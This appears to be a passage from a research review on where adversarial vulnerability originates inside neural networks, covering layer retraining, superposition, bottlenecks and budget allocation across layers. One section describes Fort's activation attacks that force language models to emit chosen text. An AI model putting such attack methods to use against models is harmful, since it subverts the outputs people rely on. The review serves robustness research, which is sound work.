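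In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) looked for similar changes in 71 public robust models with 13 architectures by comparing their 3-by-3 filters with those of ordinarily trained models of the same architecture. In the CIFAR models, the differences were largest in the first convolutional layer and in the last fifth of the network. Almost all of the robust models had many first-layer filters that only computed a weighted sum of a pixel's colour values. Gavrikov and Keuper think that these filters, followed by a ReLU, also act as thresholds. They compared the activations for clean and attacked images of a cat and found that such filters removed the perturbation from some regions, such as the cat or the background.

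The deepest filters lacked variety in ordinary models and mostly resembled blurring filters, whereas in robust models they had a richer structure. But the late filters mattered less for robustness than the first ones. In the ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues, undoing adversarial training in the last convolutional layer lowered robust accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while undoing it in the first lowered it by 34. Large differences in filter structure may therefore have little effect on robustness.

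Robust networks also seem to overfit in their late layers. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, found that early layers settled within the first few epochs of both ordinary and adversarial training, while deeper ones kept changing drastically, usually when the loss showed signs of overfitting. Their adversarially trained WideResNet resisted attacks on 98.2% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 44.2% of test images. Late layers may therefore determine how well robustness carries over to new images, even if training them alone can't make a network robust.

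Vision transformers can recognise damaged images at an earlier layer after training on images with similar damage. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photos with Gaussian blur or noise. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but they did not design the blur or noise to fool the network, so the results may not apply to worst-case attacks.

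Gao and colleagues applied the network's final classifier to the CLS token at every layer to see how the prediction developed. After fine-tuning, the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer on average, especially for blurred images. This average includes only images for which the correct class is the top prediction at some layer. A better network has more such images, so the averages before and after fine-tuning don't cover exactly the same images. The fine-tuned networks also gave the correct class a higher probability from the middle or late layers onwards.

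The gain didn't seem to come from very different features. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, on the output of the second-to-last layer. Fine-tuning barely changed the similarity between the features of clean and blurred images. Training on blur gave little or no improvement on noise, and vice versa.

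### Comparisons across training budgets

Several of these studies compared networks trained at different budgets, which again doesn't show how one fixed network responds to larger attacks.

Cianfarani and colleagues trained WideResNets of three widths at ε = 2, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. They compared layers using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same images:

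CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Each row of X and Y holds the activations for one image, minus the average activation for its set. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations match apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

In ordinary networks, layers form blocks, and the layers within a block resemble each other but not layers elsewhere. As the perturbation budget used in training rose, these blocks faded and distant layers became more alike. Cianfarani and colleagues see this as a loss of specialisation. Making the networks up to eight times as wide changed the effect only slightly.

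*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames on Data Manifolds* (2022) reports a conflicting result, using a version of CKA that compares how layers represent small changes around each image. By this measure, the layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 differed more from one another than those of an ordinary one. The two studies used different networks and datasets, but the disagreement suggests that layers can become more alike in how they arrange whole images and less alike in how they represent small changes. The 2022 paper also found that, by its measure, layers of different models became more similar as the training ε increased.

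No study here repeats block-wise retraining at several values of ε. That experiment could show whether protection against a larger attack requires retraining more layers. But if retraining had to extend deeper at 16/255 than at 4/255, that could be because training against the larger attack is harder, rather than because the attack acts on deeper layers.

### Early origin and late effect

Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that vulnerability arises mainly in the early layers, whereas the probes on ResNet152 stopped predicting the correct class only in the very last layers. These findings are compatible because the retraining experiments change the weights, while the probes only read the activations. As in the earlier example with the dog and car scores, a change can leave a probe's prediction unaffected, yet later layers can amplify it until it determines the network's output.

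Retraining the late layers isn't enough, even though they could learn to amplify the change less. In that example, the attack raised the number behind the car score to 0.1. If clean photos of cars also produce values around 0.1, the later layers need this number to recognise cars, and retraining them to ignore it would reduce accuracy on clean photos unless other numbers in the activation carry the same information. An early layer has direct access to the pixels and may learn to respond to parts of a car but not to the attacker's pattern.

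The relative changes that Bakiskan and colleagues measured are the best evidence for this explanation. They used the same kinds of network, dataset and attack as the retraining experiments, and found that adversarial training changed the perturbation's growth most in the early layers. The attack on the 17th convolutional layer of a WideResNet, described earlier, shows directly that damage at an inner layer can grow in later layers and cause a wrong answer. But that attack was designed to disturb the inner layer, so an ordinary attack on the output may work differently.

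Similarity measurements also fit this pattern. In ordinary networks, Cianfarani and colleagues found that the similarity (CKA) between the representations of clean and attacked images fell almost to zero by the last layer, but on Imagenette and a similar dataset it stayed high for up to the first third of the layers. They report that some early layers remained largely unaffected across the architectures and attack budgets they tested. This is some evidence that the early part of the profile changes little with the budget, but it doesn't show how the later part responds. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* reports that networks were more robust when clean and attacked representations were more alike, particularly near the end of the network.

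A small but consistent early change would fit both the high early CKA and the plots by Siddiqui and Breuel, in which clean and attacked activations already differed substantially after the first block. CKA subtracts the average from each set of activations, so if an attack added the same vector to every image's activation, CKA would be exactly 1, although a plot could show two separate groups. CKA can also remain high if the attack moves each image only a short distance compared with the distances between images. Siddiqui and Breuel used t-SNE, which draws similar activations close together in two dimensions, but the gaps in such a plot don't reliably indicate how far apart the activations are.

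Early layers explain only part of the vulnerability. When Bakiskan and colleagues froze two adversarially trained stages and retrained the rest of the network on clean images, robust accuracy was only 12.5%, so the later layers had introduced or restored most of the weakness. Vulnerability can therefore originate at many depths, even if a developer benefits most from retraining roughly the first half of the network.

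Nobody appears to have tested the whole explanation in one network. The probed ResNet152 probably had frozen ImageNet weights, whereas Siddiqui and Breuel trained their networks entirely on CIFAR-10. Probing partly retrained networks would show whether robust early layers prevent the late probes from failing.

A more direct test would change what individual layers receive during an attack. In a residual network, an experimenter could let one block compute its added term from the clean activation while the attacked activation continues along the skip connection. If correcting the early blocks restored the right answer more often than correcting the late ones, this would locate the origin of the error in the early blocks. Repeating the test on the same images at several values of ε would show whether that origin moves as the attack gets stronger. The skip connection must keep carrying the attacked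 activation because replacing an entire activation with its clean version would make all later layers behave as they do for the clean image, so the result would be the same wherever the replacement happened.

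## Limited layer width as an explanation

A layer may be easy to attack because it has too few dimensions for everything it represents. Some features then have to share directions, and an attacker can alter one feature by altering others. In small artificial networks, this sharing creates adversarial examples, which disappear when the layer is wide enough. In image classifiers, a narrow layer changed the pattern of an attack but hardly affected how often it succeeded. None of these experiments shows that attacks move towards narrow layers as ε grows.

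### Features that share dimensions

A feature here is a property of the input, such as "has wheels", that a layer represents as a direction in its activation. Write v_i for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i for the strength of that feature in a given input. The activation is then h = a₁v₁ + … + a_M v_M, and a later layer can read feature j by taking a dot product:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

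The first term is the true strength of feature j, and the sum is interference from other features. If all the directions are at right angles, the interference is zero, but a layer of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions from which later layers can still approximately recover each feature.

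For example, a layer with two dimensions can hold three features along v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The overlap of the first and third is 1 × 0.71 + 0 × 0.71 = 0.71. If an input contains only the first feature, at strength 1, the reading of the third is 0.71 even though the third feature is absent.

In a wider layer the overlaps can be much smaller. If few features are present at once, the interference is usually weak, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove it. But an attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary inputs never contain. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker can change the strength of every feature by up to ε. Changing them all can raise that feature's reading by ε(1 + 50 × 0.1) = 6ε, compared with ε if nothing overlapped. The overlaps help the attacker much less if the limit applies to the L2 norm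 of all the changes together, because the best attack then raises the reading by only √1.5 · ε, or about 1.22ε.

Many networks have more outputs than their last hidden layer has dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues give the examples of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

### The best attack on a linear bottleneck

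Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best L2 attack on a network that squeezes its input through one narrow layer:

h = W_e x and z = W_d h.

The encoder W_e compresses the input x into a vector h of m numbers, and W_d turns h into k class scores. Row c of W_d is the class vector w_c, so the score of class c is w_c · h. If k is greater than m, the class vectors can't all be at right angles to each other.

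An attacker who wants to move an input from class s to class t has to raise the margin z_t − z_s, which equals (w_t − w_s) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the margin by

(w_t − w_s)ᵀ W_e δ = gᵀδ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀδ is at most ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖, and it reaches this value only when δ points along g. The best perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε is therefore

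δ* = ε · g / ‖g‖,

and it raises the margin by ε‖g‖.

To see what overlap does, suppose that each of three classes has one input number, the evidence for that class, and that the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. For each class, the network writes and reads the evidence along the same direction. Stevinson and colleagues compare the three directions above with a second arrangement, in which v₃ is (0.71, −0.71). For an attack from class 1 to class 2, g is (−1, 1, 0) in the first arrangement and (−1, 1, −1.41) in the second. In the second, the attack changes the evidence for class 3 the most, even though that evidence doesn't affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more.

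The second arrangement therefore has adversarial examples. If the evidence is (0.5, 0.6, 0), the network correctly answers class 2. An attacker who raises the third number to 0.1 moves h from (0.5, 0.6) to about (0.57, 0.53), and the network answers class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. With three directions at right angles, each score would equal the evidence for its class, and an attacker could change the network's answer only by changing the correct answer too.

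In the formula for δ*, ε is only a multiplier, so doubling it doesn't change the attack's direction. The same is true of an L-infinity attack on the same margin, δ = ε · sign(g). An attacker on this network therefore has no reason to use different features when the budget is larger.

This conclusion applies to one pair of classes. At a larger ε, an untargeted attack may aim for a different class, and a targeted attack may have to overcome a third class whose score lies in between. In a deep network, g may also change as the attack moves the input.

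*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula doesn't show that superposition causes vulnerability. The formula holds for any linear network of this form, including one whose class vectors are all at right angles to each other.

### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data in which each class has its own group of input numbers, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. This let them recompute the correct class after each attack and count only genuine errors. They attacked five trained copies of each network with PGD at an L2 budget of 0.2. The cosine similarity between successful PGD perturbations and the formula's predictions was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.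 A version with a ReLU gave the same figures for the two larger networks. The match was looser for Square, an attack that uses no gradients, with a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network at a budget of 0.1.

An independent replication in 2026 found similarities of 1.00 in all three networks. The replicators think their values are higher than the original ones because they kept running PGD to find the best perturbation, whereas the original experiment stopped when the prediction first changed.

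However, close agreement with the formula is weak evidence for superposition. In the replication, targeted attacks followed the formula even when every class had its own dimension and the attacks failed. Scoring higher than random directions, which have a similarity of about zero, is also weak evidence. When the replicators kept only the random perturbations that fooled the network, the similarities were 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21, because a perturbation has to point partly along g to fool the network.

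Changing the ratio of classes to dimensions tests the mechanism better. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

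In every column, robust accuracy fell as the ratio rose. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts at any ε they tried when there was one dimension per class, so the errors in the first row may come from inputs that the networks misclassified without an attack.

The replicators attribute their higher figures for two dimensions to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. They attribute their lower figures for five dimensions to a stronger PGD attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes this setting, but the released code lacks it.

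The difference also affects Stevinson and colleagues' claim that a wider layer is more robust at the same ratio, which their own first row contradicts. In the replication, the wider layer was less robust at ratios of 1 and 2, about equal at 3 and more robust only at 4. The effect of the ratio replicated, but the separate benefit of width did not replicate clearly. Adding classes also narrows the margin between the leading classes, so overlap may not explain the whole drop.

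Two further experiments support the role of overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class vector to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not perturb its inputs, as the formula predicts. They also found that only 5% of attacks made on one network fooled another when the two had learned unrelated arrangements of class vectors, but 98% did when correlations in the training data had pushed both towards the same arrangement. The arrangement of the features therefore matters, as well as the number of dimensions.

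### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a linear bottleneck between a 12-layer vision transformer and its class scores. The bottleneck had 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 dimensions per class, which is 2 to 10 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 20 to 100 for CIFAR-100.

Pixels have no known link to particular features, so the researchers compared two quantities across classes for each successful attack. The first, w_c · (w_t − w_s), is the effect on class c's score expected from overlap between class vectors. The second, the dot product of δ with the gradient of z_c, estimates how much the actual perturbation changes that score. They calculated the correlation between the two over all classes except s and t, which the attack affects by design.

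| Dataset | Bottleneck dimensions | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

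A tighter bottleneck gave a higher correlation at all three budgets. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, for example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the class vectors. The trend was the same in ResNet-50 and in MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention. ResNet-50 kept a clean accuracy of at least 94% on CIFAR-10 at every width, so the trend doesn't depend on the narrow networks being poor classifiers.

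Some of the trend probably comes from the number of dimensions alone. To first order, the second list equals w_c · Δh, where Δh is the change in the bottleneck activation, so both lists are dot products of the same class vectors with a single vector, w_t − w_s for the first list and Δh for the second. A successful attack has to move h at least partly along w_t − w_s. Two random vectors with a positive dot product have an average cosine similarity of 0.64 in two dimensions but only 0.26 in ten. The correlation could therefore fall as the bottleneck widens even if Δh were otherwise random. A high correlation shows that a narrow layer ties the class scores together, which doesn't necessarily make the network easier to fool.

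On CIFAR-10, the difference in correlation between the narrowest and widest bottlenecks also shrank as the budget ε grew, from 0.73 at 2/255 to 0.48 at 8/255. If the network were linear and the attack always aimed at the same class, the correlation wouldn't depend on ε. In a real network, the gradients at the clean image become a worse guide as the perturbation grows, and a larger attack may aim at a different class. Either could change the correlations without any effect moving between layers, and the experiment didn't measure the other layers.

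A layer can also use few dimensions without being narrow. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional activations and no bottleneck. As they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A layer's nominal width may therefore be a poor guide to how much its features overlap.

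### Superposition or a general loss of capacity

Compression could make a network fragile even without superposition. *Trust but Verify* (2019) argues that any classifier that compresses its input is necessarily fragile. An MNIST network, for example, compresses 784 pixel values into 10 scores. If one score depends on a single direction among the 784, a random change of length ε typically moves the input only ε/28 along that direction, but an attacker can move it the full ε. The network can therefore withstand noise and still be easy to attack. This explanation involves only the amount of compression, while superposition also involves how the remaining features are arranged.

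A narrow bottleneck might also simply make a network worse at everything. To check this, Stevinson and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 vision transformers on images with 15 common kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and weather effects, and compared the results with accuracy under PGD at 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy |
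|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15% |

As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while robust accuracy was low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues reason that a general loss of capacity would have reduced both together. Shi and colleagues agree that the different trends help separate the two explanations. But accuracy on corrupted images was always 85–87% of clean accuracy, so its fall mostly reflects the fall in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy had little room to fall because it was low even at the widest bottleneck.

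The flat robust accuracy is a bigger problem for the idea that narrow layers make these networks vulnerable. Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12, yet robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and it fell as a share of the images the network could classify at all. In the small networks, by contrast, going from four classes per dimension to one raised robust accuracy from 11% to almost 99%.

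Overlap in the bottleneck therefore can't be the main limit on these transformers' robustness at 2/255. An attack probably does enough damage in the 12 layers before the bottleneck that widening the bottleneck doesn't help, which would fit the evidence from retraining early layers. A budget of 2/255 may also be so strong for an ordinarily trained network that it hides real differences that tests at smaller budgets could reveal. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

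### *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the bolder claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the primary one. They also suggest that an attacker can exploit interference at each layer in turn, so that unwanted features at one layer help activate more at the next.

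*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that adversarial vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis built their first experiment on this work, training networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one appears less often in the data, so they could control superposition without changing the layer's width. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity and attacked each with an L2 perturbation of 10% of the average input norm.

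Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Sparser data could have affected vulnerability in other ways, but Gorton and Lewis expect fewer active features to make an attack harder, which would hide the effect of superposition rather than create it.

They then reversed the experiment by training the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The resulting networks were often more robust than expected from that number, which, like the dip, suggests that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

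The number of features in the layer changed, while its width stayed at 20 dimensions. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, investigated which features adversarial training removes, using data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. However, the data made this result likely. Under the stated settings, the attack budget was roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attacker could erase or imitate any of them.

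Gorton and Lewis studied larger networks, using ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with L2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and found that the more robust networks' activations were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active features. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But Shi and colleagues note that the measure has untested confounds, and activations could become easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as varying in fewer directions.

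Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder features in each part of a ResNet-18. These are averages over 100,000 images:

| Part of the network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

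PGD had by far its largest effect in the last stage, while FGSM had almost none there. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with repeated steps can better exploit interference that builds up through the network. But the last stage of a ResNet-18 is its widest, so the result doesn't support the idea that attacks concentrate where a network is narrow. The last stage might still have the most features per dimension, but the true number of features is unknown. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may also activate more features simply because attacked activations are unfamiliar. The comparison doesn't vary the attack strength ε.

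A different way of counting features gave a conflicting result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each autoencoder feature's share p_i of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Two features with equal shares give F = 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. Adversarial training sometimes increased F while making networks more robust. F rose when the task was simple for the size of the network, and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The increases conflict with Gorton and Lewis's expectation that greater robustness requires less superposition, but they don't refute it, because the measure depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features.

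### The objection from deep, narrow networks

If networks are vulnerable because narrow layers hold more features per dimension, a deep, narrow network should be less robust than a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights and the same performance. Critics of the superposition explanation object that experiments have found the opposite. They rely on *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which introduced a rule for scaling depth and width together. Networks scaled by this rule achieved robust accuracy about 2 percentage points higher than standard WideResNets, with about half as many parameters.

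The reply is that narrower layers need not have more superposition. Suppose a wide network represents 800 features in one layer of 400 neurons, while a deep one has four layers, each with 100 neurons and 200 features. Both have two features per dimension. The critics answer that a thin layer must pack more into each neuron if it carries the same information about the input. If every layer of the deep network had to hold all 800 features, it would have eight per dimension. Resolving the disagreement therefore requires knowing how many features each layer holds, which nobody can yet count reliably. Depth may also help robustness in ways that outweigh any extra interference.

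Experiments that changed the width of one part of a network at a time also contradict a simple rule. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) narrowed each of the three stages of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness, but narrowing the last stage could improve it, until that stage became too narrow to learn the task. Limited width is therefore probably not the main cause of vulnerability, since narrowing any stage should then have reduced robustness. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) found that widening a whole network also has mixed effects, because wider networks had worse robust regularisation, the part of adversarial training meant to keep predictions stable under attack.

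### Bottlenecks at other depths

The main bottleneck experiments narrow only the layer just before the class scores. Stevinson and colleagues chose this layer because its class vectors are known features, whereas inner layers have no labelled features. Because the narrow layer's position is fixed, the experiments show how an attack uses that layer but can't show whether attacks move towards narrow layers as ε grows.

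Stevinson and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to look further inside a network, using a 12-layer CLIP image encoder and images attacked at an L-infinity budget of 0.02. They replaced the activation at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, then ran the remaining layers on the reconstruction. This restored the correct answer for only 1–2% of attacked images at layers 2, 5 and 8, and for 11% at layer 11, so the reconstructions preserved most of the attack's effect at every layer tested. The higher figure at layer 11 is hard to interpret because the reconstruction there was also less faithful and lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%.

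An experimenter could test whether stronger attacks act more at narrow layers by inserting a bottleneck of the same width after an early, middle or late layer in otherwise identical networks. They would then measure the average depth D of the attack's effect at several values of ε. The networks would need similar clean accuracy, since an early bottleneck may discard information that later layers need. If D moved towards the bottleneck as ε rose, wherever the bottleneck was, limited width would be a plausible cause, though the linear result gives no reason to expect such a shift.

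## How an attacker's budget divides among dimensions and layers

An attack can get stronger by changing more dimensions or by making larger changes. In language models, an attacker who controls twice as many dimensions can dictate roughly twice as much output text, but the detailed evidence for this comes from one depth, just after the embedding layer. If the attacker may perturb several layers under one shared limit ε, a linear calculation divides the budget among them in the same proportions at every ε. The proportions could shift if larger changes to some layers stop being useful beyond a certain point, but this assumption still needs testing.

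### Attacked dimensions and controlled tokens

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much text an attacker can dictate by changing the activations of a few tokens. It appeared at the ICLR conference as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025).

Each attack starts with a context of random tokens, which the embedding layer turns into one vector of d numbers per token. The attacker adds a perturbation P to the vectors of the first a tokens to make the model continue with a specific random sequence of t tokens. The rest of the model runs as usual. Fort optimised P for 300 steps with Adam, a standard gradient-based method, and measured the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly.

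Longer targets are harder to force. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and found that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacked tokens:

t_max = κa.

The constant κ, called the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one attacked token can control. The table shows t_max for three models.

| Attacked tokens | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B | Phi-1 |
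|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 | 124.2 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 53.4 | 261.7 | 77.3 |
| 4 | 103.2 | 510.5 | 204.5 |
| 8 | 187.1 | 910.2 | not reported |

The two Pythia models follow the law well, though each attacked token controls slightly fewer output tokens at the largest attack. Phi-1 fits less well because control grows faster than the law predicts. One attacked token controls about 32 output tokens, but when four are attacked, each controls about 51.

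Fort also let the attacker change only a random fraction f of the dimensions in each attacked token, or required one perturbation to work for n different pairs of context and target. The full law is

t_max = κfa / n.

Attacking half the dimensions of two tokens should therefore give as much control as attacking all the dimensions of one. In Pythia-1.4B, twelve combinations of f, a and n all fell close to the predicted line.

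In one example, the prompt was "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =" and the model represented each token with 1,024 numbers. Changing 25 of the numbers for the first token, "A", made the model answer "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output a 40-token poem. Both results are consistent with measurements for Pythia-410M, whose vectors have the same width. Controlling each output token in that model took about 14.6 attacked dimensions, so 25 dimensions should control one or two tokens and 1,024 should control about 70.

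The attack budget here is the number of attacked dimensions. Fort describes no limit on the norm of P, and the changes can be large. In the "turtle" example, the largest of the 25 changes is about 8.2, and together they have an L2 norm of about 17.7. The law therefore doesn't predict what an attacker could do with a small ε.

### How constant the attack resistance is

Fort explains the law by counting bits. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens needs log₂V bits to specify one of them, which is about 15.6 bits for V = 50,000. An activation vector holds d numbers of p bits each, so the attacker controls dp bits per token. If it takes χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

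κ = dp / (χ log₂V).

For Pythia-70M, d is 512 and p is 16, so one attacked token gives the attacker 8,192 bits. These control 24.2 output tokens, or about 378 bits, so χ, which Fort calls the attack resistance, is about 21.7.

| Model | Dimensions d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
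| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort calls the resistance remarkably stable, at about 16 to 25. That is a fair summary for the Pythia models, whose parameter counts differ by a factor of 40, but Phi-1 is far outside the range. The number of dimensions matters a lot, but three of the models have 2,048 dimensions and their multipliers differ by a factor of three, so something else, perhaps the training data, matters too.

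The bit count is also rough because, as Fort acknowledges, a trained model may not use all 16 bits of every number. Since each dimension has 16 bits and each output token needs about 15.6, χ nearly equals d/κ, the number of attacked dimensions per controlled token.

A comparison with text attacks gives the theory some support. Fort searched for replacement tokens at the start of a 40-token context in Pythia-70M and needed about eight of them to control one output token. An attacked activation vector was about 200 times as powerful as a replaced token. Bit counting predicts a factor of about 525, which is 2.6 times too high but fairly close for two such different attacks.

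### Why the law does not compare depths

Fort ran a few exploratory attacks at later layers, but in all the detailed experiments he perturbed activations directly after the embedding layer. He also varied the distance in the text between the attacked tokens and the target, which is separate from depth in the network. In Pythia-70M, up to 100 intervening tokens made no visible difference, and one attacked token could still control about eight output tokens from 2,000 tokens away.

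The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so counting dimensions can't predict which layers are easiest to attack. Any difference between layers would have to appear as a difference in χ. There must be such a difference near the output, because tokens exchange information only through attention. A change made after the last attention step can affect only the prediction at its own position, so the attacker can control at most one token of the target. The attack multiplier must therefore fall from dozens of tokens to one or none somewhere between the embedding and the output, and measuring κ at every layer would show where.

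Dimensions at different layers don't simply add up. An attacker who can change the same token at two layers controls 2d numbers, but with no limit on size, the later change can reproduce whatever the earlier one does to that token's own vector. The earlier change adds only its effect on other tokens between the two layers. When size is limited, the attacker has to choose how large a change to make at each layer.

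### One budget shared by several layers

Suppose an attacker adds a latent perturbation δ_l at each of several layers. Let g_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at layer l, and G_l its L2 norm. If the perturbation at that layer has size b_l, the attacker does best to point it along g_l, which raises the loss by b_l G_l to first order. With one L2 budget for all layers, the problem is to

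maximise Σ_l b_l G_l subject to Σ_l b_l² ≤ ε².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best division is

b_l = ε G_l / √(Σ_k G_k²).

Layer l's share of the squared budget is then G_l² / Σ_k G_k². This share does not depend on the budget ε, so a stronger attack perturbs every layer more, but in the same proportions.

If three layers have gains G of 3, 2 and 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1, and the shares are 64%, 29% and 7%. The attack raises the loss by √14 · ε, or about 3.74ε, compared with 3ε if the attacker puts the whole budget into the first layer.

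Huang, Deng and Pang (2026), in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive the same division for perturbations of a network's weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that perturbs the weights to raise the loss, then updates them using the gradient at the perturbed point. Huang and colleagues split a ResNet-18 into six blocks and plotted each block's share of the squared budget during training on CIFAR-100. The shares changed most rapidly in the first 40 epochs. They also trained with five perturbation radii, from 0.10 to 0.30, but compared only the resulting accuracy, so the plots don't show how the division depends on the budget.

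The proportions can depend on the budget once the loss curves. Huang and colleagues include curvature by adding a term ½q_l b_l² to the gain at each layer, where q_l measures how much steeper the loss becomes as the perturbation grows. Ignoring interactions between layers, the best sizes are

b_l = G_l / (μ − q_l),

where μ is a number that falls as the budget rises. Take two layers with gains of 3 and 2, and let only the second have curvature, with q = 1. At a very small budget, the second layer gets 31% of the squared budget. At ε = 1.41 the sizes are 1 and 1, so its share is 50%. At ε = 2.5 they are 1.5 and 2, and its share is 64%. The attack has shifted to the second layer although neither layer has a limit.

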